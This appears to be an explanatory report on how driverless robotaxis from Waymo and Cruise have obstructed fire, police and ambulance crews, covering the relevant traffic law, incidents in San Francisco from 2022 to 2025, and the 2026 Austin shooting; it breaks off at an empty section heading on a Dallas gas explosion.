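# Robotaxis and Emergency Services: Specifying Duties That Collision Avoidance Leaves Out

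## What do drivers owe emergency crews, and how much of it is written down?

A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver. Fleets of them now work in several American cities, and the largest belongs to Waymo, a sister company of Google. Engineers and regulators judge these cars mainly by how rarely they crash. Police, fire and ambulance crews (first responders) also need the cars to get out of their way and follow their instructions.

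On 1 March 2026 a gunman killed three people and injured 15 others in a nightlife district of Austin, Texas. The first emergency call came at 1:58am. About eight minutes later a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street in front of an ambulance, according to The Austin Chronicle's report of what a county ambulance service commander told council members. The ambulance driver had to look for another route (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) describes a bystander's video in which the car fills the street and inches forward. A police officer walks up and talks to the company through the car's speaker, and after at least a minute the car drives into a parking garage. The ambulance service said the delay was brief and had no significant effect on patients.

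Waymo told FOX 7 Austin, for *Austin 6th Street shooting*, that the car was on its way to collect a rider when it reached a blocked road and began a U-turn. Waymo said the car "briefly yielded" when an ambulance appeared during the turn. The car stopped for the ambulance, as a driver should, but it blocked the street by stopping where it did.

The automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do all the driving, and the operator is the company that runs the fleet. Operators employ remote assistants. *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, defines these as people who give a car information, advice or a new goal from a distance when it meets a situation it cannot manage. Remote assistants do not steer or brake; someone who does so from a distance is a remote driver. When the system cannot continue a trip, it brings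 the car to a minimal risk condition, which the same rules define as "a stable, stopped condition".

### The written duties

Austin is under Texas law, but California's code is more useful to read closely because San Francisco's fire crews were among the first to encounter many robotaxis. The central rule, the California Vehicle Code's *Section 21806* (2024), applies when an emergency vehicle approaches with its siren on and a red light showing. Every other driver must yield, pull over at once to the right-hand side of the road without blocking an intersection, and stay there until the vehicle has passed, unless a traffic officer directs otherwise. Section 21708 bans driving "upon, over, or across" a fire hose unless the crew has fitted something to protect it. Section 2800, in the copy that FindLaw publishes, makes it an offence to "willfully" disobey a uniformed officer's lawful "order,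 signal, or direction".

Section 22500 of the California Vehicle Code forbids stopping within 15 feet of a fire station's driveway entrance. According to the Legislative Counsel's digest for *Assembly Bill No. 2491* (2016), offenders face a civil penalty. The section exempts a stop that is "necessary to avoid conflict with other traffic", which could arguably cover a car that halts out of caution in front of a station. Under section 22500.2, the driveways of police stations, ambulance depots and hospitals get the same 15 feet only where a local authority passes an ordinance. Section 22500.1 keeps cars out of fire lanes only where a sign or red paint marks them.

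Section 21707 of the Vehicle Code, a little-known rule, bars ordinary motor vehicles from operating in the block where a fire crew is dealing with an emergency, unless a police officer or firefighter directs them to. If the nearest intersection is more than 300 feet from the emergency, the ban applies only within 300 feet of it. Read literally, the rule does not allow a car already in the block to drive out.

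The table sorts the duties by how much of each the law supplies.

| Grade | Duty | Where California has it | What the driver still has to work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written plainly | Pull to the right and stop for a siren | Section 21806 | Little, if the kerb is free |
| Written plainly | Do not drive over an unprotected fire hose | Section 21708 | Whether the thing on the road is a hose |
| Written plainly | Obey a uniformed officer | Section 2800 | What a wave of the arm means |
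| Written plainly | Do not stop at a fire station's driveway | Section 22500 | Whether other traffic excuses the stop |
| Written, hard part left to judgment | Let the ambulance through when the right side is full | Section 21806, which covers only the duty to yield | Which way to move, how far, and whether to cross a line or a red light |
| Written, hard part left to judgment | Keep out of the block where a fire crew is working | Section 21707 | How to leave if already inside |
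| Unwritten | Leave before the crew has to ask | Nowhere in these sections | When one's presence has become a nuisance |
| Unwritten | Do not stop where a ladder truck must set up | Section 22500.1, for marked fire lanes only | Where the truck will need to stand |
| Unwritten unless a city legislates | Keep ambulance and hospital driveways free | Section 22500.2 | Which driveways an ambulance uses |

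The core of the duty to give way to an ambulance is therefore set out in statute, as are several duties that most drivers have probably never looked up. Other American states have similar rules. The Arizona Legislature's *Crossing fire hose*, for example, contains nearly the same ban, with an exception for traffic that the fire official in command directs over the hose. The statutes lack detail about what drivers should do on a crowded street.

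### When there is no room on the right

Section 21806 works well on a road with a free kerb, but it gives no instruction for when a driver can't reach the right-hand edge, as on a narrow street with parked cars along both sides or in a full lane at a red light. Official guidance fills a little of the gap. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* tells drivers already in an intersection to continue through it and then pull over. A California Highway Patrol guide restates the whole duty with the words "as reasonably necessary", which are not in the statute and leave the decision to the driver.

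In Canberra, ACT Policing's *Emergency vehicles* advises drivers with nowhere to go to stay put and let the emergency vehicle drive around them. That is sensible on a wide road, but on Nueces Street, where a car had stopped partway through a U-turn, following it would have prolonged the blockage. No fixed instruction seems to cover both streets, because the right move depends on where the gap is and who else is about to move into it. *Cooperative Automated Vehicles* (Loke, 2018) treats this as a coordination problem. Every car near the ambulance may receive the same warning, but each has to choose its own best move, using information about itself and its neighbours, so that together they open a path. Each must also detect when the ambulance has passed.

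Britain leaves even more to judgment than California. Rule 219 of the Highway Code, in the chapter *Road users requiring extra care (204 to 225)*, is worded as advice ("should"), while other rules in the same chapter use a capitalised "MUST" and cite a law. Drivers should consider the emergency vehicle's route and "take appropriate action to let it pass", while obeying all traffic signs, and should avoid mounting the kerb. South East Coast Ambulance Service's *Be Blue Light Aware* applies the part about signs strictly, telling drivers not to make way if they would have to break the law to do it. Under that advice, a driver at the front of a queue at a red light should stay put even with an ambulance behind, though many people would edge forward anyway and some would think it heartless not to.

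Germany shows that a legislature can write down at least some of the missing detail. On motorways and out-of-town roads with two or more lanes in one direction, drivers must form an emergency corridor as soon as traffic slows to walking pace, whether or not they hear a siren. Germany's Federal Ministry of Transport says the gap must be between the far-left lane and the lane next to it. In the U.S. Army's *Fines for not forming "Rettungsgasse"*, a police chief inspector in Wiesbaden says drivers should form the corridor before an emergency vehicle is in sight.

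This rule suits a machine much better than "take appropriate action". A car can measure the trigger and drive to the required position, and it doesn't have to guess what the ambulance driver intends. But the rule works because motorways are regular, and it does not apply inside towns, where robotaxis mostly operate. There, German drivers are bound by broader duties, among them the first section of the road code, the Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (2013), under which nobody may obstruct another road user more than is unavoidable in the circumstances. That duty covers every case in the table, but an engineer can learn almost nothing from it about what the car should do.

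### How people learn the rest

Legislators could leave these gaps because they were writing for people, who already know a good deal when they get behind the wheel. Some of that knowledge comes from instruction. The California handbook tells learners to follow the orders of a police officer or firefighter even when these conflict with signs, signals or laws, a conflict that might otherwise make a cautious beginner freeze. More comes from imitation. A driver who has not yet worked out where a siren is coming from sees the cars ahead pulling over and does the same.

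Drivers and emergency crews also communicate by gesture. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of how drivers deal with one another, separates legal norms, which are the traffic rules, from social norms, which drivers follow although no one enacted them. In its example, a lane change in heavy traffic, the law forbids the collision but does not describe how one driver should make a gap for another, so drivers settle it with waves, turn signals and small changes of speed. An ambulance in a jam poses the same kind of problem with more at stake. A paramedic can point at a gap, or lean out and shout, and a human driver who has never read section 21806 will understand.

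Drivers also make way to avoid blame. Germany fines drivers 200 to 320 euros and suspends their licences for a month if they fail to form a corridor for emergency vehicles. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), reminded robotaxi developers in a July letter that human drivers who impede emergency crews face fines and even jail. Drivers who aren't punished still face the embarrassment of being stared at for blocking the way.

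The drafters of the statutes assumed that a person would be in the car. The California Vehicle Code prohibits parking beside a fire hydrant, but makes an exception if a licensed driver is sitting in the front seat and can move the car at once. The drafters trusted that driver to see the fire engine and go. A robotaxi has nobody in that seat, so the exception doesn't cover it, even if it could pull away faster than a person would. The drafters made a similar assumption when they used the word "willfully" in the officer rule. The word suits a driver who understood the order and ignored it, but it is hard to apply to software that never classified the officer's arm as a signal. Regulators have had to write separate rules for driverless fleets.

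Human drivers do not set a high standard. In December 2023, several drove past the emergency vehicles shielding a fire scene in Paso Robles, California, and struck the supply hose, damaging it and delaying water to the fire, according to the fire service's statement to KEYT (2023). In Germany, the corridor rule is very clear, yet police complain in Polizei NRW's *Rescue lane saves lives* that many motorists do not know they must keep off the hard shoulder when forming a corridor, and that some drive up the corridor to get ahead. Instruction and fines have produced drivers who mostly, but not reliably, give way, and whom a person in uniform can usually correct on the spot.

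### Unwritten in law and absent from the objective

Whether a legislature has written down a duty is a separate question from whether that duty is part of a car's safety objective. The safety objective is the quantity that engineers build a driving system to improve and that others judge it by, usually the rate or severity of collisions.

A driver can break a legal duty to emergency crews without causing a collision. California's ban on driving over fire hoses has stood in its present form since 1959, but a car that rolls slowly over a hose hits no vehicle or pedestrian, so a collision count would omit it even if a crew lost its water. Conversely, avoiding collisions can call for behavior that is only advised. Britain's Rule 219 advises drivers not to brake harshly on the approach to a junction when an emergency vehicle is near, because the driver behind may not have the same view. A system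 built purely to avoid collisions could be expected to do this even without the rule.

California's definition of the minimal risk condition also focuses on crashes. Under the DMV's rules, the purpose of the stopped state is "to reduce the risk of a crash", so a car standing still across the path of an ambulance can fully meet the definition. The same rules also require a manufacturer to argue, in a document called a safety case, that its system poses no unreasonable risk of "accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". A late ambulance can make an injury worse, so a regulator that wanted to count blocked ambulances as a safety failure would find some support in the safety case requirement, though not in the definition of the minimal risk condition.

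Robotaxis have had trouble even with plainly written duties, which suggests that missing law is not the main problem. One of the plainest duties in the code is to obey a person directing traffic. An Austin police lieutenant told the council meeting in April 2026 that the cars had struggled with human traffic control since July 2023 and complied more with traffic signals than with officers, the Chronicle reported. In November 2026, Waymo issued a recall, a formal safety-defect filing, partly over how its cars handle intersections where a person directs traffic, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

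## What happened when robotaxis first met fire crews in San Francisco in 2022 and 2023?

Two companies ran driverless cars in San Francisco in 2022 and 2023: Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The state decided where and when they could operate. The DMV issued permits for the cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission for carrying passengers. The city had no permitting power, as officials explained in *San Francisco's Experience with Driverless AVs* (2023), a presentation to the board of the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). When the cars got in the way of its fire engines, the city could do little except complain to the state.

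### The first blocked engine

At about 4am on 5 April 2022, a fire engine on its way to a three-alarm fire (one big enough to need reinforcements) came up behind a working garbage truck and needed the opposite lane to pass it. A Cruise car with nobody inside, coming the other way, stopped beside the truck and blocked that lane. The engine had to wait until the garbage truck's driver ran back and moved the truck. The City of San Francisco (2022) told the commission in *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Cruise LLC's Application* that any human driver would have been expected to reverse. The fire injured people and damaged property, but the city did not say that the delay had made either worse.

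Cruise did not dispute much of this. According to the blog post *Cruise Robotaxi delays SFFD fire truck*, the company said its car had detected the engine, pulled to the right, stopped and called for remote assistance, and that the delay lasted less than 25 seconds. Pulling to the right and stopping is very nearly what section 21806 of the Vehicle Code requires of a driver, but the lane was too narrow for an engine to pass a stopped car. The city concluded that stopping is not always the right way to reach a minimal risk condition. The fire department asked Cruise for a meeting about the incident but still had not had one six weeks later.

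The police could not fine anyone either. In California, an officer who cites a driver for a moving violation must take the driver's name and signature, and a driverless car has no one to give them. A person who fails to yield to a fire engine pays $490 and gets a point on their licence, but Cruise would have paid nothing.

In June 2022 the commission allowed Cruise to charge for rides in up to 30 cars, between 10pm and 6am, outside the downtown core. The city had welcomed the night-time start because fewer people would be on the streets.

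### Hoses, tape and wires

On 12 June 2022 a Cruise car ran over a hose that firefighters were using at a fire. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, pointed out in its *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter (0002)* (2023) that driving over a hose in use can seriously injure the crew.

The following January another Cruise car drove into a fire scene on Hayes Street and kept rolling towards the hoses. A firefighter shouted at it twice, banged on the hood and finally smashed a front window, and the car stopped. The city dated the incident 21 January in one filing and 23 January in another, while the firefighter's report, one of dozens published by the local news site Mission Local (2023), gives 22 January. On 24 January, further along the same street, a Cruise car stopped on top of a hose, between a crew and their engine. The firefighters needed several minutes to reach an operator through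 the car's intercom, and several more passed before the car moved.

Waymo had similar trouble on 9 February, when one of its cars crept towards a hose full of water after an explosion and fire at a house in the Sunset District. Footage from a police officer's body camera, obtained by Mission Local, shows the officer ordering the car to stay where it is and putting a burning flare in front of it, but the car keeps coming. The police eventually got it into park in the middle of the intersection, where the officer noted that it worked fairly well as a barricade.

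During a windstorm on 21 March 2023, two Cruise cars drove up Clay Street, through caution tape that closed the road, and into overhead transit wires that the storm had brought down. The wires caught on the equipment on the cars' roofs, and the cars kept climbing the hill for half a block until the wires pulled tight enough to stop them. Luckily, the wires had no power. People understand that tape across a street means the street is closed, even if they could easily drive through it. The firefighter who wrote the report said the cars had to learn to recognise the tape.

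When Mission Local asked about these incidents, Cruise said it was proud of its safety record and had a great relationship with the fire department. Fire officials agreed about the relationship, but one said Cruise did "not have a good product."

### The fire department's log

The firefighters' accounts come from a form for "Unusual Occurrences", which wasn't designed for counting robotaxi incidents. An incident was logged only if a crew member wrote it up. Mission Local had about 15 of these reports by the start of May 2023. At the end of that month, *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution* (City of San Francisco, 2023) summarized 18 for the commission, most of them about Cruise. In June the department renamed the form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident". By early August there were 55 reports.

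The increase is hard to interpret because both companies were driving more and crews may also have become more willing to file reports. Someone wrote "Number 3 today!" on one April report and noted that many more incidents were going unreported.

The city also kept a broader tally of incidents, which had reached almost 600 by August. The city compiled it from emergency calls, staff reports, the press and social media, and included erratic driving and unexpected stops of every kind, even those that delayed only buses or ordinary traffic. The smaller figure is the count of trouble with fire crews.

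*CPUC Status Conference* (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023), prepared for a hearing before the commission on 7 August 2023, sorts the fire department's approximately 50 written reports from that year into five categories. The table pairs each category with a case that seems to fit it, from the reports Mission Local published.

| Category | Example from 2023 | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping in the way of crews travelling to an emergency | 21 March: a Waymo turned across the path of a fire engine with its siren on, at Palou and Newhall streets, and stopped | The car moved about a minute later |
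| Stopping at a fire station | 7 June: a Waymo blocked Engine 2 inside its station on Powell Street, two days after another had done the same | Remote staff took more than eight minutes to get the car moving |
| Hitting or nearly hitting crew or equipment | 12 June: a Cruise car drove at a firefighter who was guiding an engine as it reversed on Lincoln Way | The firefighter got clear, and the engine, now without a guide, hit a parked car |
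| Driving into a fire scene | 5 August: a Waymo parked between a fire engine and a burning car at the Legion of Honor museum | The crew walked their hose around it |
| Driving unpredictably near a response | 21 March: a Waymo edged over to let a fire truck pass on Dolores Street, then swerved and sped up behind it | The truck's driver accelerated away |

Some of the cars broke a written rule, but others broke none that is easy to name. On 14 July, a Cruise car stood outside an occupied apartment building that was on fire, blocking both places where Truck 5 could have set up its ladder. The truck waited 30 seconds, but the car did not move. An ordinary driver would probably have left when they saw the truck arrive.

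The reports also show how little the companies' remote staff could do. On 9 May a Waymo stopped behind a fire truck that was backing into its station on Webster Street. A firefighter leaned in through the car's window to speak to an attendant, who said that neither of them could move the car. The window rolled up while they were still talking. The truck's crew drove around the block so that the car could leave. By late July firefighters had little patience left. At Station 5, they put a traffic cone on the hood of a Cruise car that had come dangerously close to their truck. A Cruise representative asked them to take it off so that the company could move the car remotely. The firefighter in charge refused to remove the cone until a person arrived to drive the car.

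### The vote to expand

While these reports accumulated, both companies were asking for fewer restrictions. In December 2022 Cruise applied to run paid rides all over the city at all hours, starting with 100 cars and adding more as it saw fit. In its protest the following month, the city asked the commission to limit the fleets' growth rather than take the cars off the road. It wanted fleets to grow in steps, to 100, then 200, then 400, and to stay out of downtown at rush hour until they had run for several months without much disruption. It also asked for public data on the location and duration of each unplanned stop in a traffic lane. The companies did not have to report these stops to the commission.

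According to SFMTA, Cruise considered such stops an appropriate and safe response to difficulty. City officials replied that a stop that avoids an imminent crash does not show safe driving if the car's own behaviour created the danger. The city's argument was still about crashes, whereas the fire crews objected that the cars were in their way.

In May 2023 the commission's staff published a draft decision that recommended approving Cruise's request with no new conditions, though they accepted that cars entering emergency scenes were hazardous to first responders and the people needing help. Their test was whether Cruise had submitted a complete and reasonable plan for the safety of its passengers. They also called the safety record encouraging because Cruise had reported five collisions and no injuries under its paid-service permit, but neither the test nor that record would have reflected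 a blocked fire engine.

The city challenged the commission's collision figures, pointing out that the five collisions had happened in only 87,283 miles of driving. Using a wider set of Cruise's miles and crashes from June to November 2022, it calculated an injury crash rate 6.3 times the national average. Neither that multiple nor the commission's five collisions is strong evidence. The multiple rests on four crashes and compares a dense city with the whole country, including rural roads.

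The commission postponed its vote twice while it sought better data on stalled cars and fire-scene intrusions, according to ABC7 News' *Robotaxis may start charging fares 24/7 in San Francisco*. At the August hearing, Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson said that crews had sometimes spent up to half an hour dealing with a single robotaxi. "It is not our job to babysit their vehicles," she told the commissioners, according to SFist's *Cops, Firefighters, and of Course Tax Drivers Tee Off on Self-Driving Robotaxis* (2023). Her department warned in its slides that a fire can double in size in a minute.

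Waymo said it had trained 2,500 first responders, more than 900 of them in San Francisco's police and fire departments. Cruise had held training sessions in person and made instructional videos. City officials answered that this training did not address the problems crews were actually having, and that the cars needed better training. They said an officer directing traffic cannot safely leave an intersection to talk to a remote adviser about one car. The officials seem right, because training can teach a firefighter whom to call, but in most of the logged cases the crew needed the car to move before anyone had time to call. When the city and the companies reviewed a sample of incidents together, both companies also acknowledged mistakes by their remote advisers.

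On 10 August the commission voted 3 to 1 to let both companies charge for rides across the city, day and night, with no limit on the number of cars.

### The week after the vote

The next day about ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach neighbourhood and blocked traffic for 20 minutes. Cruise blamed wireless connectivity, according to InsideEVs' *Cruise Robotaxi Collides With San Francisco Fire Truck, One Injured*.

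The most serious accusation of the period concerns the night of 14 August, when paramedics were treating a badly injured pedestrian at Seventh and Harrison streets. They wrote afterwards that two Cruise cars had delayed the ambulance's departure and that the delay, "no matter how minimal", had contributed to a poor outcome. The man died 20 to 30 minutes after reaching hospital. The fire department said that the Cruise cars had stopped in the two right-hand lanes of a four-lane, one-way street and that a police car in another lane also had to move before the ambulance could leave, according to TechSpot's *Cruise denies self-driving taxis hindered ambulance response*.

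Cruise denied all of this and showed its footage to The New York Times. In a statement printed in KTVU's *San Francisco Fire Department says Cruise cars hindered life-saving efforts*, the company said that one car had driven off when the light turned green and the other had stopped in its lane to yield to the people directing traffic. It said that vehicles, including another ambulance, were passing the stopped car on its right, and that the ambulance carrying the victim left as soon as he was on board.

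A month later the fire department and the transport agency said in a joint statement that a city bus had struck the man, and that press reports that the fire chief blamed Cruise for his death were "inaccurate", according to SFist's *Pedestrian Who Died in August Incident the SFFD Blamed on Cruise Vehicles* (2023). The transport agency runs the buses, so it was not neutral, but the fire department had been Cruise's harshest critic and it signed the statement too. Cruise itself said that one of its cars was stopped in a lane at the scene, so some delay is plausible, but there is no good evidence that it caused the man's death.

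Three nights later, at about 10pm on 17 August, a fire engine hit a Cruise car at Polk and Turk streets. An ambulance took away the car's passenger, whose injuries Cruise believed were not severe. Police told Fox Business that the engine had its lights and siren on (*Cruise robotaxi crashes into firetruck in San Francisco*). Cruise said its car had entered the intersection on a green light and had identified the engine almost as soon as it came into view. Drivers must yield to a siren even on a green light, but they can do so only once they notice it.

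Within a day of the collision, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. The department negotiated a voluntary cut because its only formal sanctions at the time were to suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The overview lists the blocked emergency crews, the frozen cars and the collision among the events that led to the cut. Crews had been reporting blocked engines and damaged hoses for 16 months, but no regulator had cut a fleet until a passenger was hurt.

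In September the city asked the commission to reconsider both approvals, and two members of Congress, Nancy Pelosi and Kevin Mullin, wrote to the federal regulator NHTSA, citing some 50 fire department incidents. Cruise replied that it already reported more on-road data than the makers or operators of most other vehicles, according to *Bay Area Lawmakers Want Cruise and Waymo to Turn Over Safety Data* (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2023).

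### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise's driverless service ended because of a different kind of incident. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver at Fifth and Market streets knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. It should have stayed where it stopped, unlike the cars that had blocked fire engines by standing still when crews needed them to move.

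On 24 October, California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) announced the suspension of Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. The DMV based its order on driverless testing on the crash and on what Cruise told officials at a meeting the next day. It wrote that Cruise failed to disclose the pullover manoeuvre at that meeting, and that the manoeuvre had increased the risk of further injury to the pedestrian and may have caused it. Assembly staff recount the allegation that Cruise paused the video before the part that showed the dragging. The fire department's complaints had helped to bring about the smaller fleet in August, but the DMV did not give them as the reason for the October suspension, although people sometimes remember it as the state's response to them.

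Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and General Motors later stopped funding the service. Waymo kept its permits and went on growing.

On the day of the suspension, city officials briefed the transport authority's board on the first attempts to fix the problems. The city's emergency managers had begun sending both companies an electronic notice of each active fire, giving its location and how far away to stay. The fire department had asked for cars that stay further from crews, leave a scene faster and let firefighters move them. Cruise and Waymo both said they had improved their software. The officials told the board it was too early to know whether any of this would work, and the suspension took Cruise's driverless cars off the road before the city could find out.

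## What has gone wrong at emergencies since robotaxi fleets grew?

After Cruise's collapse, Waymo expanded far beyond San Francisco. It began driving in San Antonio, Dallas and Houston in one week of February 2026, The Texas Tribune reported. By July it had driverless cars in 11 American cities, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). More cars meant more encounters with emergency crews. A simultaneous failure could also involve more cars than the ten Cruise vehicles that failed together in North Beach in 2023.

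Two incidents in 2025 were warnings. On 8 June, San Francisco's dispatchers sent robotaxi companies several messages asking them to keep their cars out of an area. The dispatchers then had to call Waymo's hotline for first responders five times, and spent 38 minutes on the phone without getting effective help. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the episode in a footnote, but is mostly about a much worse day six months later. In October, a Waymo entered a fire scene in Austin and backed over a hose. A fire battalion chief told council members that the car was still stuck there after the hose had filled with pressurised water, according to The Austin Chronicle.

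### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) described Waymo cars that stopped abruptly with their hazard lights blinking, and others that stopped in the middle of an intersection, forcing drivers to swerve around them.

The table combines two accounts of the day filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo (2026) filed one in January, and SFMTA filed the other in February on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency management departments.

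| Time | What happened | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00pm | The first traffic lights fail | Waymo |
| 2:20pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it to make room for more crews | SFMTA |
| About 3pm | Waymo starts calling cars back because its own depots have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5pm | Cars' requests for human help at dark lights rise well above the usual number | Waymo |
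| 5:14pm | An ambulance sets out for a call near Natoma and Seventh streets, and a disabled Waymo stops it on the way | SFMTA |
| 5:28pm | City staff ring the hotline to have that car moved | SFMTA |
| 5:32pm | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, and the city messages the companies to avoid the area | SFMTA |
| 5:43pm | A dispatcher rings the hotline about a Waymo that fully blocks Grant Avenue and is holding up another fire crew | SFMTA |
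| 5:53pm | A dispatcher is still on hold about the Grant Avenue car | SFMTA |
| 5:55pm | Waymo suspends its service. City staff ring again to ask when someone will come for the car that stopped the ambulance | Both |
| 6pm to 8pm | Reports of robotaxi trouble reach their peak | SFMTA |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA did not report what happened to the patient. It found 42 robotaxi incidents between 2pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. But it warned that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

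At a dark traffic light, drivers should stop and then take turns, as at a four-way stop. Waymo built its cars to do the same, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post from the following week. The trouble arose because a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may cross, and it stays where it is until someone answers. Waymo added this check as a precaution when its service was new. The answer usually comes promptly, so a car waits only briefly at a single broken light.

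When a third of the city loses power, many cars may need the same answer within the same hour. If requests arrive faster than the assistants can handle them, the queue grows, and a car with an easy question can wait behind all the others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noted that some robotaxis in pictures from that night were blocking others. To clear such a jam, someone has to free particular cars first, which may be difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Smith also raised the possibility that a power cut could take down wireless networks, leaving no car able to reach an assistant.

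According to SFCTA, Waymo told city supervisors at a hearing on 2 March 2026 that the same surge had slowed the hotline, and apologised for the disruption. On the day of the disruption, dispatchers rang the hotline 31 times between about 3pm and 8pm. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. Emergency calls from the public were about 40% above average that day. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly, as he had in June.

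The backlog does not explain every incident. Waymo says the surge began at about 5pm and its cars had no notable trouble with dark traffic lights in the first hours, but firefighters had to move a Waymo at the substation at about 2:20pm. Waymo does not separately explain that incident in its filing.

Waymo had 829 cars in the area affected by the outage, but accounts often exaggerate the number. SFCTA wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), an analysis of a robotaxi bill, put it at thousands. There were 1,593 stoppages, which the state defines as stops of two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, and one car could have several. Waymo said some of these were unrelated to dark traffic lights, because the count includes cars held up by congestion. More than 96% of the stoppages ended when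 the car drove on by itself. In the other 63 or so, people had to retrieve the car, sometimes after it had parked out of the way.

These figures do not show how long the cars blocked the street, and Waymo declined to tell the supervisors. A two-minute stop and a 40-minute stop each count as one stoppage, and in either case the car might then have driven away unaided. In January, a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company said it knew of two cars that crews had moved by hand, but the city found at least four such incidents.

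The cars waiting at dark traffic lights failed in the ordinary traffic duty of going when it is your turn. The car near Natoma Street failed to let an ambulance through. The one on Grant Avenue obstructed a crew on its way to a working fire, and the city had sent two messages about the area before the dispatcher called. SFMTA's filing does not show whether the car was already there when the first message went out, but if it was, it should have left.

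Waymo called the outage a "novel challenge" and told the commission that it raised no safety or reliability issue for the state's new rules to address. But Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that "this is not an edge case", because California loses power all the time. A fleet in the city should also expect large power cuts because the city, much of which burned after the 1906 earthquake, is planning for another major one.

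### The Austin shooting

The mass shooting in Austin came ten weeks later. A Waymo stopped in front of an ambulance on Nueces Street and moved only because a police officer got in and drove it away, according to Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026). This took about two minutes, FOX 7 Austin reported. The ambulance service's view that the delay did not harm patients is plausible, because its chief said crews had been on the scene within 57 seconds, according to CBS News, so other crews were already there when the ambulance encountered the car.

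A few minutes later, a second blockage drew less attention but involved more cars. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh streets. Four or five Waymos had lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe, and ambulances were backing up behind them. Police and firefighters tried to wave the cars south for several minutes, according to the fire battalion chief, Matt Holmes. The traffic light went through several cycles in that time, but the cars did not leave until someone reached Waymo's remote assistants.

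An Austin police lieutenant has said that the cars obey traffic lights more readily than they obey officers. That does not quite explain what happened at Guadalupe Street, because a car obeying only the light should have left on the first green. Something else seems to have held at least the front car in place, possibly the crowd. At a council meeting on 29 April, officials played a video of another Waymo that had frozen near the shooting because of all the people on foot, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*.

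The cars were not supposed to be in the area. When Austin's dispatchers expect a large response, they email the robotaxi companies to keep their cars at least 1,000 feet away for an hour or more. The car on Nueces Street stopped about a block and a half from the bar where the shooting happened. Council member Paige Ellis said the companies put the closure into effect about half an hour after the dispatchers' message. Roger Patterson, a commander in the ambulance service, said the zone was also much smaller than the city had expected.

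Waymo replied that it had set up its first zones as soon as the city told it of an incident, and had enlarged them as the city told it more about the scale. Both accounts could be true if Waymo quickly closed off a small area and took half an hour to extend it. Neither side has published the times needed to check this. Even a prompt zone might have come too late for the car on Nueces Street, but it could have kept some of the others away from Guadalupe.

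Waymo did not attend the April meeting. It said it had already answered officials' questions in private, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and told the Chronicle it had given them a detailed but confidential overview of the night. Krista Laine, a council member, said the public deserved to hear the discussion (FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo declines to meet with Austin leaders*). The public therefore knows what the crews saw but not why the cars at Guadalupe Street stayed put. Holmes said his department had offered to lay out hoses and stage intersections so that Waymo could practise with hand signals, but the company had yet to accept. Waymo said it regularly uses feedback from local partners to improve its emergency procedures, and that its closures for major events had since become at least as large as the city asks for.

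### What officials told the federal regulator

In March 2026, first responders from Austin and San Francisco met privately with NHTSA, according to a WIRED report summarised in Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, said her city was seeing "backsliding of some things that had been improved upon." Officials complained that Waymo's cars froze when people at an emergency tried to deal with them, and that crews sometimes waited up to three minutes to reach a human at the company. Waymo told WIRED that it had contacted San Francisco officials about setting up clearer lines of communication.

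Carroll's charge is more serious than a complaint about isolated failures because it implies that improvements to software or procedures can later disappear. However, there is little public evidence of a decline. Jalopnik does not identify which improvements were lost, and it wrongly places the Austin shooting in San Francisco, so its details call for some caution. San Francisco's records show that the hotline had already failed in June 2025, when the average call lasted longer than in December. Austin's police date their trouble with hand signals to July 2023. These problems may have worsened in early 2026, but the records are better evidence that they had never been resolved.

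Hand signals matter more than the complaints about phone lines might suggest. According to SFMTA, San Francisco's firefighters first wave at a robotaxi in their way, then try to talk to the company through the car's speaker, and move the car themselves if the company can't. If the car obeyed the wave, the other two steps would be unnecessary.

### The Dallas gas explosion

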